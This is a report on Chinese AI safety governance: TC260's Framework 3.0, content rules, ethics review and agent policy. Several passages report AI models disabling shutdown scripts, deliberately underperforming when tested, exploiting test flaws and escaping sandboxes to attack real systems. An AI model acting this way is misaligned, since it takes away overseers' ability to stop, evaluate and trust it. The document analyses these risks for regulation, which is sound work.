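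The new principle 1.5 no longer mentions alignment, but version 3.0 elsewhere lists insufficient alignment during training as one reason a model's safety mechanisms may fail. The reference to human survival moved to principle 1.1, which in 2024 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 has since added threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) to that list.

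### From speculation to reported behaviour

A boxed passage on unexpected autonomous behaviour in version 3.0 cites industry reports that a few models refused to stop when users ordered them to, and carried on with their tasks after changing or disabling the shutdown script. A few others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. Some models went further and exploited flaws in their test environment to improve their scores, escaped their isolation and broke into real systems outside.

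The box gives no model names, company names or dates. The last item resembles a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times attributes the intrusion to "escaped" agents from OpenAI. Chinese officials were concerned about such cases before version 3.0 appeared. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

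On this account, only part of the 2024 scenario has come true. TC260 now treats the unauthorised acquisition of permissions and outside resources as a risk of present models. The box contains no case of a model copying itself, becoming self-aware or competing with humanity for power. It does include models refusing shutdown and deceiving evaluators, which were not in the earlier scenario. So TC260 has partly replaced its old worry with a more ordinary one, in which a model causes trouble because it is trying to finish a task or score well on a test.

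The official texts describe loss of control most plainly when discussing cyberattacks. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal might break the rules, decide on its own to attack, and carry out the attack. In severe cases, this could cause large incidents without warning. The risk doesn't depend on the agent being conscious or wanting power, so it is easier to test and easier for engineers to take seriously.

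The reports are limited evidence of loss of control. A model that disables a shutdown script during an experiment has departed from its instructions, but the experimenters can normally still turn off the computer. In Li's terms, the system has broken its rules, but people have not yet lost their hold on it. Researchers also often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would occur in normal use. The break-ins are stronger evidence because they affected real systems outside any test. People could still investigate and respond afterwards, though, so these were failures of containment rather than a permanent loss of control.

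Much of the Framework's advice depends on testing, but the Framework acknowledges that deceptive behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt a system. In a state-television report carried by China National Radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, which helped draft the Framework, described an approach in which tests change as the technology does. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them.

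Several layers of checking are better than one, especially when a company wants to hide a bad result. They help less if the model behaves misleadingly in tests, because all three groups may be looking at the same behaviour. Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre that also helped draft the document, admitted in the same report that compliance testing was incomplete. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of how strong safety guardrails are.

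Version 3.0 also warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models. It criticises closed models too, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders find them hard to audit.

### How the grading works

TC260 moved slowly towards grading AI systems. In 2024 it suggested classifying and grading them by their features, functions and uses, but its framework only sorted risks by kind. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four risk levels and sets requirements for each.

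Version 2.0 added a scale for grading risk by where people use the system (the application scenario), how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three dimensions in principle 1.2 and the grading principles in Appendix 1, and told readers to match their countermeasures to the risk level. A commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews also describes five levels in version 3.0, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

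Suppose, for example, that a provincial power company uses an AI model to draft maintenance reports for one substation. The setting is sensitive, but the model does a simple job for about twenty engineers, who correct its mistakes before anyone acts on them. A reasonable assessor might call the risk low or moderate and ask for routine testing and a record of errors.

The company then lets the same model recommend how to route electricity across the province. At this much larger scale, a tired dispatcher who accepts a bad recommendation could cut off power to a hospital, which might be a considerable risk. The company should check that dispatchers have enough time and information to disagree, and should practise running the grid without the model.

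Finally, the company connects the model to the switches and lets it plan and act for hours without approval. All three dimensions are now high, and a grade of "major" or "extremely serious" would be defensible. This stage calls for circuit breakers and a human decision at the most dangerous steps. The company would also need to test the circuit breakers against a model that tries to get around them. The model's parameters could be identical at every stage, which is a good reason to grade the use as well as the model.

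But the same method could underrate a very capable model that nobody uses yet. If an assessor scored each dimension from 1 to 5 and gave a laboratory's new model 5 for intelligence, 1 for application and 1 for scale, the average would be about 2.3, which suggests a moderate risk. If the assessor used the highest score instead, the risk would be rated extremely serious. Averaging may be sensible for ordinary products, since a clever system with a trivial job does little damage. The highest score is the safer guide for a model that could break out of its test environment, because the model can do harm before anyone has given it a job.

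A formal standard could settle how to combine the dimensions. Within ten days of releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft one. The standard's working title refers to grading AI "applications", which suggests that a product or service would receive the grade. Sheehan and Singer say TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the scale. This suits a power grid or a hospital, whose regulators know what an accident looks like. A general-purpose model still in the laboratory belongs to no sector, so someone would have to take responsibility for grading it.

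"Extremely serious", the highest risk level in a TC260 document, does not carry a ban. It means a company should take great care, but other rules determine whether the company may go ahead. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits the risks it calls "unacceptable".

### The final decision in the trustworthy-AI criteria

Version 2.0 added an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, with human control as the first. TC260 called for a system of human control "at critical stages" so that people keep the final decision-making authority. The appendix also appears in version 3.0, as Appendix 3.

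The 2025 wording is narrower and more practical than "always under human control". It requires the system to wait for human approval only at critical stages. In the power company example, cutting supply to a whole district might be a critical stage, while moving a small load between two lines would not be. TC260 leaves others to decide which stages are critical. A company in a hurry could choose very few, and an overly cautious one could choose so many that approval became routine.

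A final decision is also only useful if the person can still change the outcome. If an agent has already sent a dangerous file to a hundred outside servers, it is too late to ask a manager whether to proceed. This is one reason to have circuit breakers as well, since people may need to interrupt a system between the points where it asks permission.

OhmyNews reports that the criteria in the appendix to version 3.0 also include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The Korean commentary concludes from this that Americans worry about technology escaping human beings, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society. TC260 has counted foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks since 2024, which partly supports this view. But the contrast is overstated, because version 3.0 also covers models that refuse shutdown, which would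 be a problem under any political order.

### A new aim, or more advice

Some Chinese experts saw the 2025 revision as a turning point. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. He called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily. He reads the Framework as protecting the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

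Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also thought the treatment of extreme risks was among the most important changes. In an essay quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he said it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", citing AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. In comments quoted by China Daily, he put more weight on diplomacy, describing version 2.0 as a further alignment with international norms, including ideas such as trustworthy AI.

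Hong's claim is well supported. The risk of losing control took up one sentence in 2024 but had its own principle and countermeasures a year later, and version 3.0 added reported cases. Wang's claim is harder to accept as stated. As in 2024, the opening principles of version 3.0 make AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and describe preventing and defusing risks as the starting point and goal. The ethics norms of 2021 already contained the demand that AI always stay under human control. The change in 2025 was that this demand appeared in a document that guides the writing of technical standards.

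Where this language appears may matter more than its wording. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by late 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They also caution that political control of content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk.

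Chinese policymakers may not share the most pessimistic reading of these passages. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that they generally regard AI as powerful but governable, not as an approaching extinction event. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says in the same piece that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Version 3.0 fits this description fairly well. It mentions human survival and catastrophic risk, but also calls for regulatory sandboxes that give new technology room for trial and error, an approach that works as long as people can undo the errors.

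Of the four questions for a red line, the Framework best addresses who should check. Li Yangchun's scheme gives companies, third parties and regulators each a part in checking. Version 3.0 divides the duty to act between governments, which write rules and monitor, and companies, which should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. But it cannot legally bind any of them. In his state-television interview, carried by Hangzhou Net, Wen Yuheng said companies have a commercial reason to follow it anyway, because customers may trust those that do.

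The Framework is weakest at specifying which acts are forbidden and what follows a breach. "Ensure that AI is always under human control" describes a result, and a company cannot tell from it which experiment to cancel. The passage on refused shutdowns describes what models did, but not what developers must not build or release after seeing such behaviour. The Framework itself imposes no penalty. The day after the release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that version 3.0 sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

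TC260 aptly uses the term "bottom line" (底线) in principles 1.1 and 1.5. A regulator could develop a red line from it, for example by forbidding the release of any model that has disabled its shutdown mechanism in testing until an independent laboratory has confirmed a repair. That rule would specify an act and could carry a penalty, and it would need tests similar to those that produced the reports in version 3.0.

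TC260's opening principles call for active research into "consensus norms" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that such norms do not yet exist. The term could mean norms shared between countries, and China could already have stricter ones of its own. However, neither principle 1.5 nor the passage on refused shutdowns mentions any, and a document on preventing loss of control would be an obvious place to cite them. Researchers developing the norms would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to build or release, and how to measure them in a model that may be hiding what it can do.

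## What is prohibited now and which models the rules reach

China's enforceable AI bans mostly concern what a service may generate and how it may treat its users. The main ones are in the 2023 measures on generative AI and in the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026. Neither text forbids building or running a model that people cannot stop. The rules on ethics review come closest to addressing that problem, because they cover research as well as products and single out highly autonomous systems.

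### The content bans of 2023

The CAC and six other bodies issued the interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), in July 2023, with effect from 15 August. Article 4 applies to people who use a service as well as to those who provide it. Its first paragraph forbids generating content that:

- incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country
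- endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image
- promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- is violent, obscene, or false and harmful.

The list ends with a general reference to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, which suggests that the drafters were largely restating bans that already applied online.

The second paragraph of Article 4 is less strict than the first, which forbids some output outright, such as calls for Taiwan's independence. The second requires "effective measures" against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and similar grounds, from the design of the algorithm to the running of the service. A provider that took reasonable precautions may still have complied even if its chatbot once gave a sexist answer.

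These bans would probably cover some dangerous abilities. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent, for example, would presumably endanger national security. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is a harder case. The commands it types are text, and an official question-and-answer on the measures defines generative AI technology as models that can generate text, images, audio or video. But the bans in Article 4 were plainly written with speech and pictures in mind. A prosecutor would more naturally use the hacking laws, which apply to the people behind an attack whatever tool they use.

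The heaviest penalty in the measures themselves is an order to suspend the service. The April 2023 draft also included fines and a power to end a provider's use of generative AI, but the CAC dropped both from Article 21, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Fines have to come from other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, which since its 2025 amendment has allowed up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) for the most serious violations.

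Under Article 14, providers that find illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training the model, and report the case, according to the English text on CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights. So a Chinese rule can already require a developer to change a model as well as delete an answer.

Enforcement mostly comes in campaigns. In 2025 the CAC ran one against the misuse of AI and another against problem algorithms on online platforms, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The April 2026 campaign also covered weak security review and poor control of training data, according to Legal 500. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report AI-related violations.

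Private lawsuits add some pressure. In a case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. Both the campaigns and the lawsuits concern products already on the market and have had little to do with dangerous abilities in the underlying models.

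### What the tests measure

The measures do not explain how a company can show that its model complies with Article 4. TC260 filled that gap in February 2024 with a technical document, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024). A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since taken over its approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- breaches of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion (8 risks)
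- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation (7)
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in demanding uses, such as medical information, automatic control and critical infrastructure (2).

A company tests for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions from a second bank, which contains questions it ought to refuse. A third bank contains legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The third test prevents a company from passing the second by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

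A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for a chatbot, since the provider can delete a bad answer and retrain the model. The same pass mark would be far too low for obeying a shutdown command, because a single failure could be irreversible.

TC260 did consider more capable models. The document's general provisions tell providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks corresponds to deception or self-copying, and neither has a pass mark, so a company could follow the test procedure fully without learning anything about them.

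Part of the reason may be that good tests are scarce. CAICT says the available ways to identify and test for AI risks are seriously inadequate. It also cites an experiment in which o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, did not shut down when instructed to in 7 of 100 runs, so the ministry's researchers know about this problem.

### The rules on AI companions

The rules on human-like interaction services, Order No. 21, took effect on 15 July 2026. Under Article 2, as translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to maintain an emotional relationship with the user.

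According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 of the rules repeats much of the 2023 list of banned content and adds content that encourages or glorifies suicide. It also bans providers from indulging users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer, and from manipulating users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 14 forbids offering virtual partners or family members to minors.

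Article 14 is probably the clearest red line in China's AI rules because it prohibits a specific act, makes the provider responsible, and has both the CAC and the app stores check compliance. The authorities can order a provider to correct a violation and can suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can close the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (at most about US$30,000) if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company would hardly notice a fine of this size, so the main deterrent is losing the service.

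The rules also turn part of the 2021 ethics norms into an enforceable duty. Under Articles 19 and 20, providers must give users an easy way to leave, such as a button or a spoken command. When a user chooses to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major safety risk must act, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service.

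The rules therefore let someone who uses a companion app insist that it stop, but they don't cover an AI agent that ignores an engineer's stop command, because they exclude work assistants, customer service, question-answering, education and scientific research. China has a separate policy for agents.

### From a finished model to a public launch

Suppose a company wants to open a new chatbot to everyone in China. It would normally go through these steps:

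1. It checks whether the filing rules apply. They cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (具有舆论属性或社会动员能力), a test that also appears in the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, as the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) sets out. A general-purpose chatbot open to the public will normally meet it.
2. An ethics committee reviews the project, if it may pose ethical risks.
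3. The company cleans its training data and tests the model against the 31 risks.
4. It writes a security assessment and submits it with its filing to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the material before passing it to the national office.
5. Once cleared, it launches the service, with visible labels and hidden identifiers on what the model generates.
6. After the launch, it deals with complaints, removes illegal content, retrains the model where necessary and cooperates with inspections.

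A company that runs a companion service has extra duties. It must carry out a safety assessment before launch, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when new technology significantly changes the service. According to Latham & Watkins, the provincial offices review these reports in writing every year and can inspect a provider that has not done its assessment. App stores must confirm that the assessment and filing are complete before they list the app.

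For a public chatbot, filing works much like a licence, and in 2023 companies waited for clearance before opening their chatbots to the public. This gives regulators a chance to stop a launch, but for a critical model that chance may come too late. The break-ins described in Framework 3.0 began in test environments, and a model can escape from a test environment well before its developer has anything to file.

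### Ethics review and autonomous systems

The ethics review measures apply earlier, while a system is still in development. Their final title is *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that the industry ministry and nine other departments adopted them on 20 March 2026. The public heard about them two weeks later, through Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). According to Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), they were issued and took effect on 2 April. The departments most likely signed the text in March and published it in April.

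The measures cover scientific research and technology development that may pose risks to public safety, health, human rights or the environment, according to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*. The draft that CSET translated applied only to activities in mainland China. The general science ethics rules of 2023 already required organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involved sensitive fields.

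The industry ministry described the procedure in an explanation in China Electronics News (2026). The head of a project applies to the organisation's own committee or to an outside service centre, which examines whether the system is controllable and trustworthy, among other things. It can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. For three kinds of development, an outside panel of experts must then review the committee's opinion:

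- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The panel reports within 30 days, and the committee makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. Approved projects on this list need a follow-up review at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for other projects. If the ethical risks change greatly, the whole process starts again. Article 32 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so the measures have no penalty scale of their own.

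The third kind, highly autonomous systems, is the closest thing in China's binding rules to a category for critical models. It depends on both what a system can do and where people use it, and the review happens during development. The expert panel adds an outside opinion, which matters because the first reviewers may be the developer's own colleagues.

But the category's limits are unclear. The ministry's explanation does not define "highly autonomous", and a company wanting to avoid the panel could describe its system as a tool that only advises. The Chinese word for the risk, 安全, means both "safety" and "security". A broad reading would include a model that hacks into outside computers, while a narrow one would limit the list to systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

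A further exception, in Article 26, lets an organisation skip the expert review if its AI is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on generative AI, synthetic media or recommendation algorithms, provided that regulators check ethical requirements in that process. The ministry wants to spare companies from going through two similar procedures, which is reasonable for a chatbot whose main risk is political or offensive content. But for a model with dangerous abilities, the exception could replace a review of its autonomy with one designed mainly to check content.

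It is too early to know how strict the reviewers will be. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

### What triggers a duty

None of these rules classifies models by general capability or by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that China's earlier AI regulations focused on content, algorithms and data. Their triggers would bring some critical models under supervision but not others.

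| Trigger | Main rule | A model it would cover | A model it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service to the public in China | 2023 measures on generative AI | A frontier model behind a public chatbot | The same model inside a laboratory |
| Influence on opinion or ability to mobilise people | Security assessment and filing; expert ethics review | A model that can run a persuasion campaign | A model whose only dangerous skill is hacking |
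| Lasting emotional interaction | 2026 rules on companions | A frontier model that poses as a friend | A work assistant |
| Sector | Rules of the finance, health, transport or energy regulator | A model that approves loans | A general model that nobody has yet put to work |
| Critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity Law and a 2021 State Council regulation | A model connected to a power grid | A model on an ordinary company's servers |
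| High autonomy where safety or health is at risk | Expert ethics review | A system that drives trucks unaided | Possibly, an autonomous coding agent |

Some Chinese rules set numerical thresholds based on the number of people involved. Companion services have user thresholds, and Chambers notes that anyone who stores facial data on more than 100,000 people must register with the local cyberspace authority. The commerce ministry's proposed export controls would depend on a model's size or ranking, but they would apply only when a developer wants to send the model abroad.

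Counting users is defensible because officials can verify the number and most harm from ordinary products grows with it. Capability is harder to measure, especially if a model deliberately underperforms on tests. But counting users means that a companion app with 100,000 monthly users would need an assessment, while a far more capable model with fifty users inside a company might not. Regulators could use training compute as a rough substitute for capability and check it before anyone used the model. A compute threshold would miss unusually capable small models and include some harmless large ones, so it would be a better reason to test a model than to ban it.

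### One model in four situations

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws. In one of the company's own tests, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down. The company's duties depend on what it does next.

A company that offers a public chatbot in China must assess the model's security, file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and keep prohibited content out of the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot outputs instructions for attacking a bank, the CAC can demand a correction and suspend the service.

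The 31 risks covered by the tests do not include resisting shutdown, and the model could answer questions about Chinese history perfectly and still be able to break into computers. A conscientious company might report the rewritten script in its assessment, and an alert official might then block the launch, but the standard procedure does not require the company to look for such behaviour. A suspension would also stop only the public service, so the company could keep running the model for its own staff.

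The 2023 measures do not apply to AI used only inside a company, because Article 2 excludes AI that is not offered to the public. Regulators added this exclusion after receiving comments on the draft, according to Han Kun in *平衡与发展* (2023). Han Kun's lawyers welcomed it because it spared developers much of the compliance work during research and let other companies use AI internally with less worry. The exclusion makes good sense for an office that uses a model to summarise meetings.

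For the Shanghai model, ethics review is the main safeguard. The company's committee should examine the project, and on the broad reading of 安全 an outside panel should as well. On the narrow reading, the committee's approval is enough, and the next review may be a year away, by which time the company could have trained several new versions. General laws on networks and data still apply, and would matter a great deal if the model broke into someone else's system. But none of the rules described here would require the company to tell the CAC about the rewritten script while the model remained inside the company.

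**Weights on a foreign platform.** The company now uploads the model's weights to an American website. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public inside China, and a downloadable file on a foreign site doesn't fit that description well. If a start-up in Chengdu builds a public chatbot from the file, the start-up must do the assessment and filing. In its 2024 document, TC260 also told providers to build only on models filed with the authorities. The original developer still needs ethics review for its work in China. If the commerce ministry adopts its export controls, the developer might also need a licence.

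The gap here is the largest of the four. Apart from the proposed export controls, none of these rules requires the developer to show, before uploading the model, that strangers can run it safely. Any limits the developer sets for itself are voluntary. The CAC could later order the developer to take down the file, but others would already have copied it.

Framework 3.0 addresses the people who download such models. A television interviewer mentioned its red lines for them but named none of the forbidden acts. In the reply published by 华侨网, Wen Yuheng wanted stronger safeguards where the risk turns out to be high and lighter ones where it is low. The Framework is guidance, so a user who ignores its prohibitions faces a penalty only if the same act breaks a binding rule. Even then, a user abroad may be beyond China's reach.

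CAICT gives a more ordinary example of shared responsibility. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, left a network port open without a password by default when running models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Attackers could then reach the model from outside and steal data or feed it false information. CAICT argues that simple safeguards applied after release do not work well because harm from open-source AI involves so many parties.

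**Use in a power grid.** A grid operator connects the model to software that switches power lines. The public never uses this system, so the 2023 measures do not apply, but other duties are stricter than in the first three situations. The 2021 State Council regulation requires operators of critical infrastructure to check their security at least once a year and report serious incidents. Power-sector rules require grid companies to isolate the networks that control the grid from their office networks, which should make it difficult to run the switches through an ordinary cloud service.

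This is also the clearest case for expert ethics review, because the system would make decisions with little human help and a mistake could cut power to a hospital. China's two largest grid companies belong to the central government, so they would apply for review to the responsible central department instead of a provincial one. The experts could refuse to endorse the project until the company showed that dispatchers can shut the model off and run the grid without it.

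However, the measures let the experts decide whether to ask for that demonstration. They also refer to research and development, so a grid company that buys a finished model might argue that it has developed nothing. Its supplier in Shanghai could reply that it built a general-purpose model and never intended it for power lines. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the company that connects a model to a critical system to apply for the review, no matter who trained the model, and by requiring the supplier to hand over its test results, including those from the test with the rewritten script.

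## Keeping the final decision over AI agents with people

An ethics panel that reviews an autonomous system every six months can ask whether people are able to stop it, but it cannot follow the system's daily actions. In one afternoon, an AI agent might send forty emails, move money and delete a folder. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens as a result, whereas an agent acts without waiting for that check. Zhao points out that security researchers have found attacks that manipulated open-source agents into unauthorised actions.

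For people to keep control of an agent, someone has to decide beforehand what it may do, and be able to interrupt it while it works and undo what it did.

By spring 2026 Chinese regulators had a practical reason to write these powers down. China's national vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws associated with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Another state centre found counterfeit OpenClaw add-ons carrying Trojan viruses. Companies were still adopting the agent. Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company, told Xinhua it had given its entire workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw.

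### The policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry published "implementation opinions" on agents. The agencies defined an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute on its own. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, they also made safety and reliability "bottom-line requirements" from research through rollout, and called for a governance system with clear bottom lines and red lines.

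In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控). CNA translates the risk named in the policy as "operational loss of control". Because the phrase appears alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, it probably refers to an agent misbehaving during its work. That is a much smaller event than the struggle for power in TC260's early scenario, and a company can prepare for it.

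The opinions usefully list what preparing would involve: people should be able to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. Recovery is new. The 2021 ethics norms and Zhang's "stop button" were about halting a system, but an agent may do a lot of damage before it is halted.

The Chinese text is worded less strongly than CNA's account, which presents the list as a requirement on developers. It puts the four abilities under "agent toolchains", in a chapter on building up the technology, as abilities that better security tools should improve. The sentence doesn't require anyone in particular to have them by a certain date.

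The provisions on users are closer to rules. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of Caixin's analysis, lists three tiers of decision: those only the user can make, those the agent can make once the user has authorised it, and those the agent can make on its own. Users keep the right to know and the final decision, and an agent may not go beyond what they authorised.

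Since the third tier exists, the "final decision" probably means that the user chooses what to hand over and can overrule the agent afterwards. The right to know therefore has to include prompt notice, because a user who learns an hour later that the agent has sold her shares can't undo the sale.

The policy prohibits agents from exploiting their control over data, or using human-like techniques, to spread harmful values or take advantage of users through algorithms. This limits what an agent may do to its user but has little to do with whether the user can stop it.

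### Why the opinions do not bind

The document is policy, although City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* makes it sound like law. Its Chinese title uses the word 意见 ("opinions"), and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses "implementation guidelines". The CAC official said it carries out the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, which are also policy. A regulator therefore could not fine a company simply for ignoring it, although the same conduct might break the Cybersecurity Law or another statute.

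The policy may still have some influence. Wang Xinrui of the law firm Shihui Partners, quoted in the Caixin digest, thinks it is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies. City News Service reports that the government encouraged state procurement of agents for some of the policy's 19 approved uses. A ministry that buys agents could require in its contracts that people keep the right to a final decision, and suppliers would then have to build that in.

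City News Service also reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. However, the three departments promised only to "support" (支持) the drafting of the standards, so each sector's regulators still have to produce them.

The departments also wanted agents to spread quickly. The policy serves a State Council target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. Officials were also concerned with keeping technology out of foreign hands. Just over two weeks earlier, China had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents.

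### Identity papers and a mandatory standard

To suspend an agent, people first need to know which agent it is. In May 2026, the market regulator and the Standardisation Administration published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of documents that set out how agents from different developers should recognise and talk to each other. Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026) describes the agents' identities as digital ID cards. 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* counts eight documents in the series, while Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) counts seven.

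According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов* (2026), the second and third parts of China's national standard for AI agents cover an agent's identity from registration to retirement. This includes issuing and checking its credentials, and suspending, restoring or revoking its identity. Agents should prove their identity before they interact, and their access should depend on the result.

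Suspending an agent's credentials lets people restrain it without reaching the machine it runs on. If banks, shops and other services all refuse a suspended agent, it can keep running but can't do much through them. The method depends on every service checking credentials. An agent that breaks into a server through a software flaw shows none, so credentials are more useful against a confused agent than against one evading its operators.

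The GB/Z documents are also voluntary, since "GB/Z" marks guiding technical documents rather than mandatory standards. State television nevertheless spoke of a "closed-loop system" for all agents, as Anews reported, and officials are exploring a national registration platform. In late July TC260 added a draft guide recommending that companies providing agents use authentication and access controls, as MLex reported in *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). The consultation closed on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

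China is preparing a binding security standard for AI agents. On 27 June the Standardisation Administration, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, most of them for products such as farm machinery and electric wheelchairs. The first on the list is 智能体应用安全基本要求, officially translated as "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". The CAC is responsible for the standard, and TC260 manages the drafting. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre, which had warned about OpenClaw.

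The notice allows 18 months for the agent standard, the longest period for any of the 29 standards, and this is the only one for which it also orders an English edition. In mid-September CNA reported that drafting had begun and quoted Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying the standard would be the world's first of its kind. No draft was known to be public at that point, so the title is the only wording available.

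By the end of December 2027, eighteen months from June 2026, agents and smart devices will already be in use almost everywhere in China's key sectors if the State Council meets its target. Companies will have designed their products, connected them to customers' systems and got used to whatever level of approval was convenient. Requiring a way to undo an agent's actions would be easier before then than after.

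### The agent appendix of Framework 3.0

Until the standard arrives, the most detailed guidance is Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", which takes up about nine pages in Chinese. OhmyNews likens its demands to the way a company manages staff, from hiring to departure:

1. **Identity.** Each agent receives a unique identity of its own.
2. **Least privilege.** It gets only the permissions that its task needs.
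3. **Human approval.** A person signs off on high-risk operations.
4. **Retirement.** When the agent is no longer needed, the organisation revokes its credentials and clears away any processes it left running.

An IT department may give a backup program its own account and limited rights, and later close the account, but still treat the program as a tool. The Korean commentary therefore reads too much into similar measures for agents when it concludes that China now treats them as members of an organisation and no longer as tools. The comparison with staff can also mislead, because an agent, unlike an employee, can start copies of itself.

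In the body of the Framework, TC260 groups the risks of agents under four headings: misused identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Identity and least privilege mostly address the first and limit the damage from the others. An agent with exactly the right permissions can still misunderstand what its user wanted, or act on false information that someone planted in its memory earlier. Of the four demands, only human approval could catch such a mistake before the agent acts on it, so the quality of that approval matters a lot.

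### An agent that pays the bills

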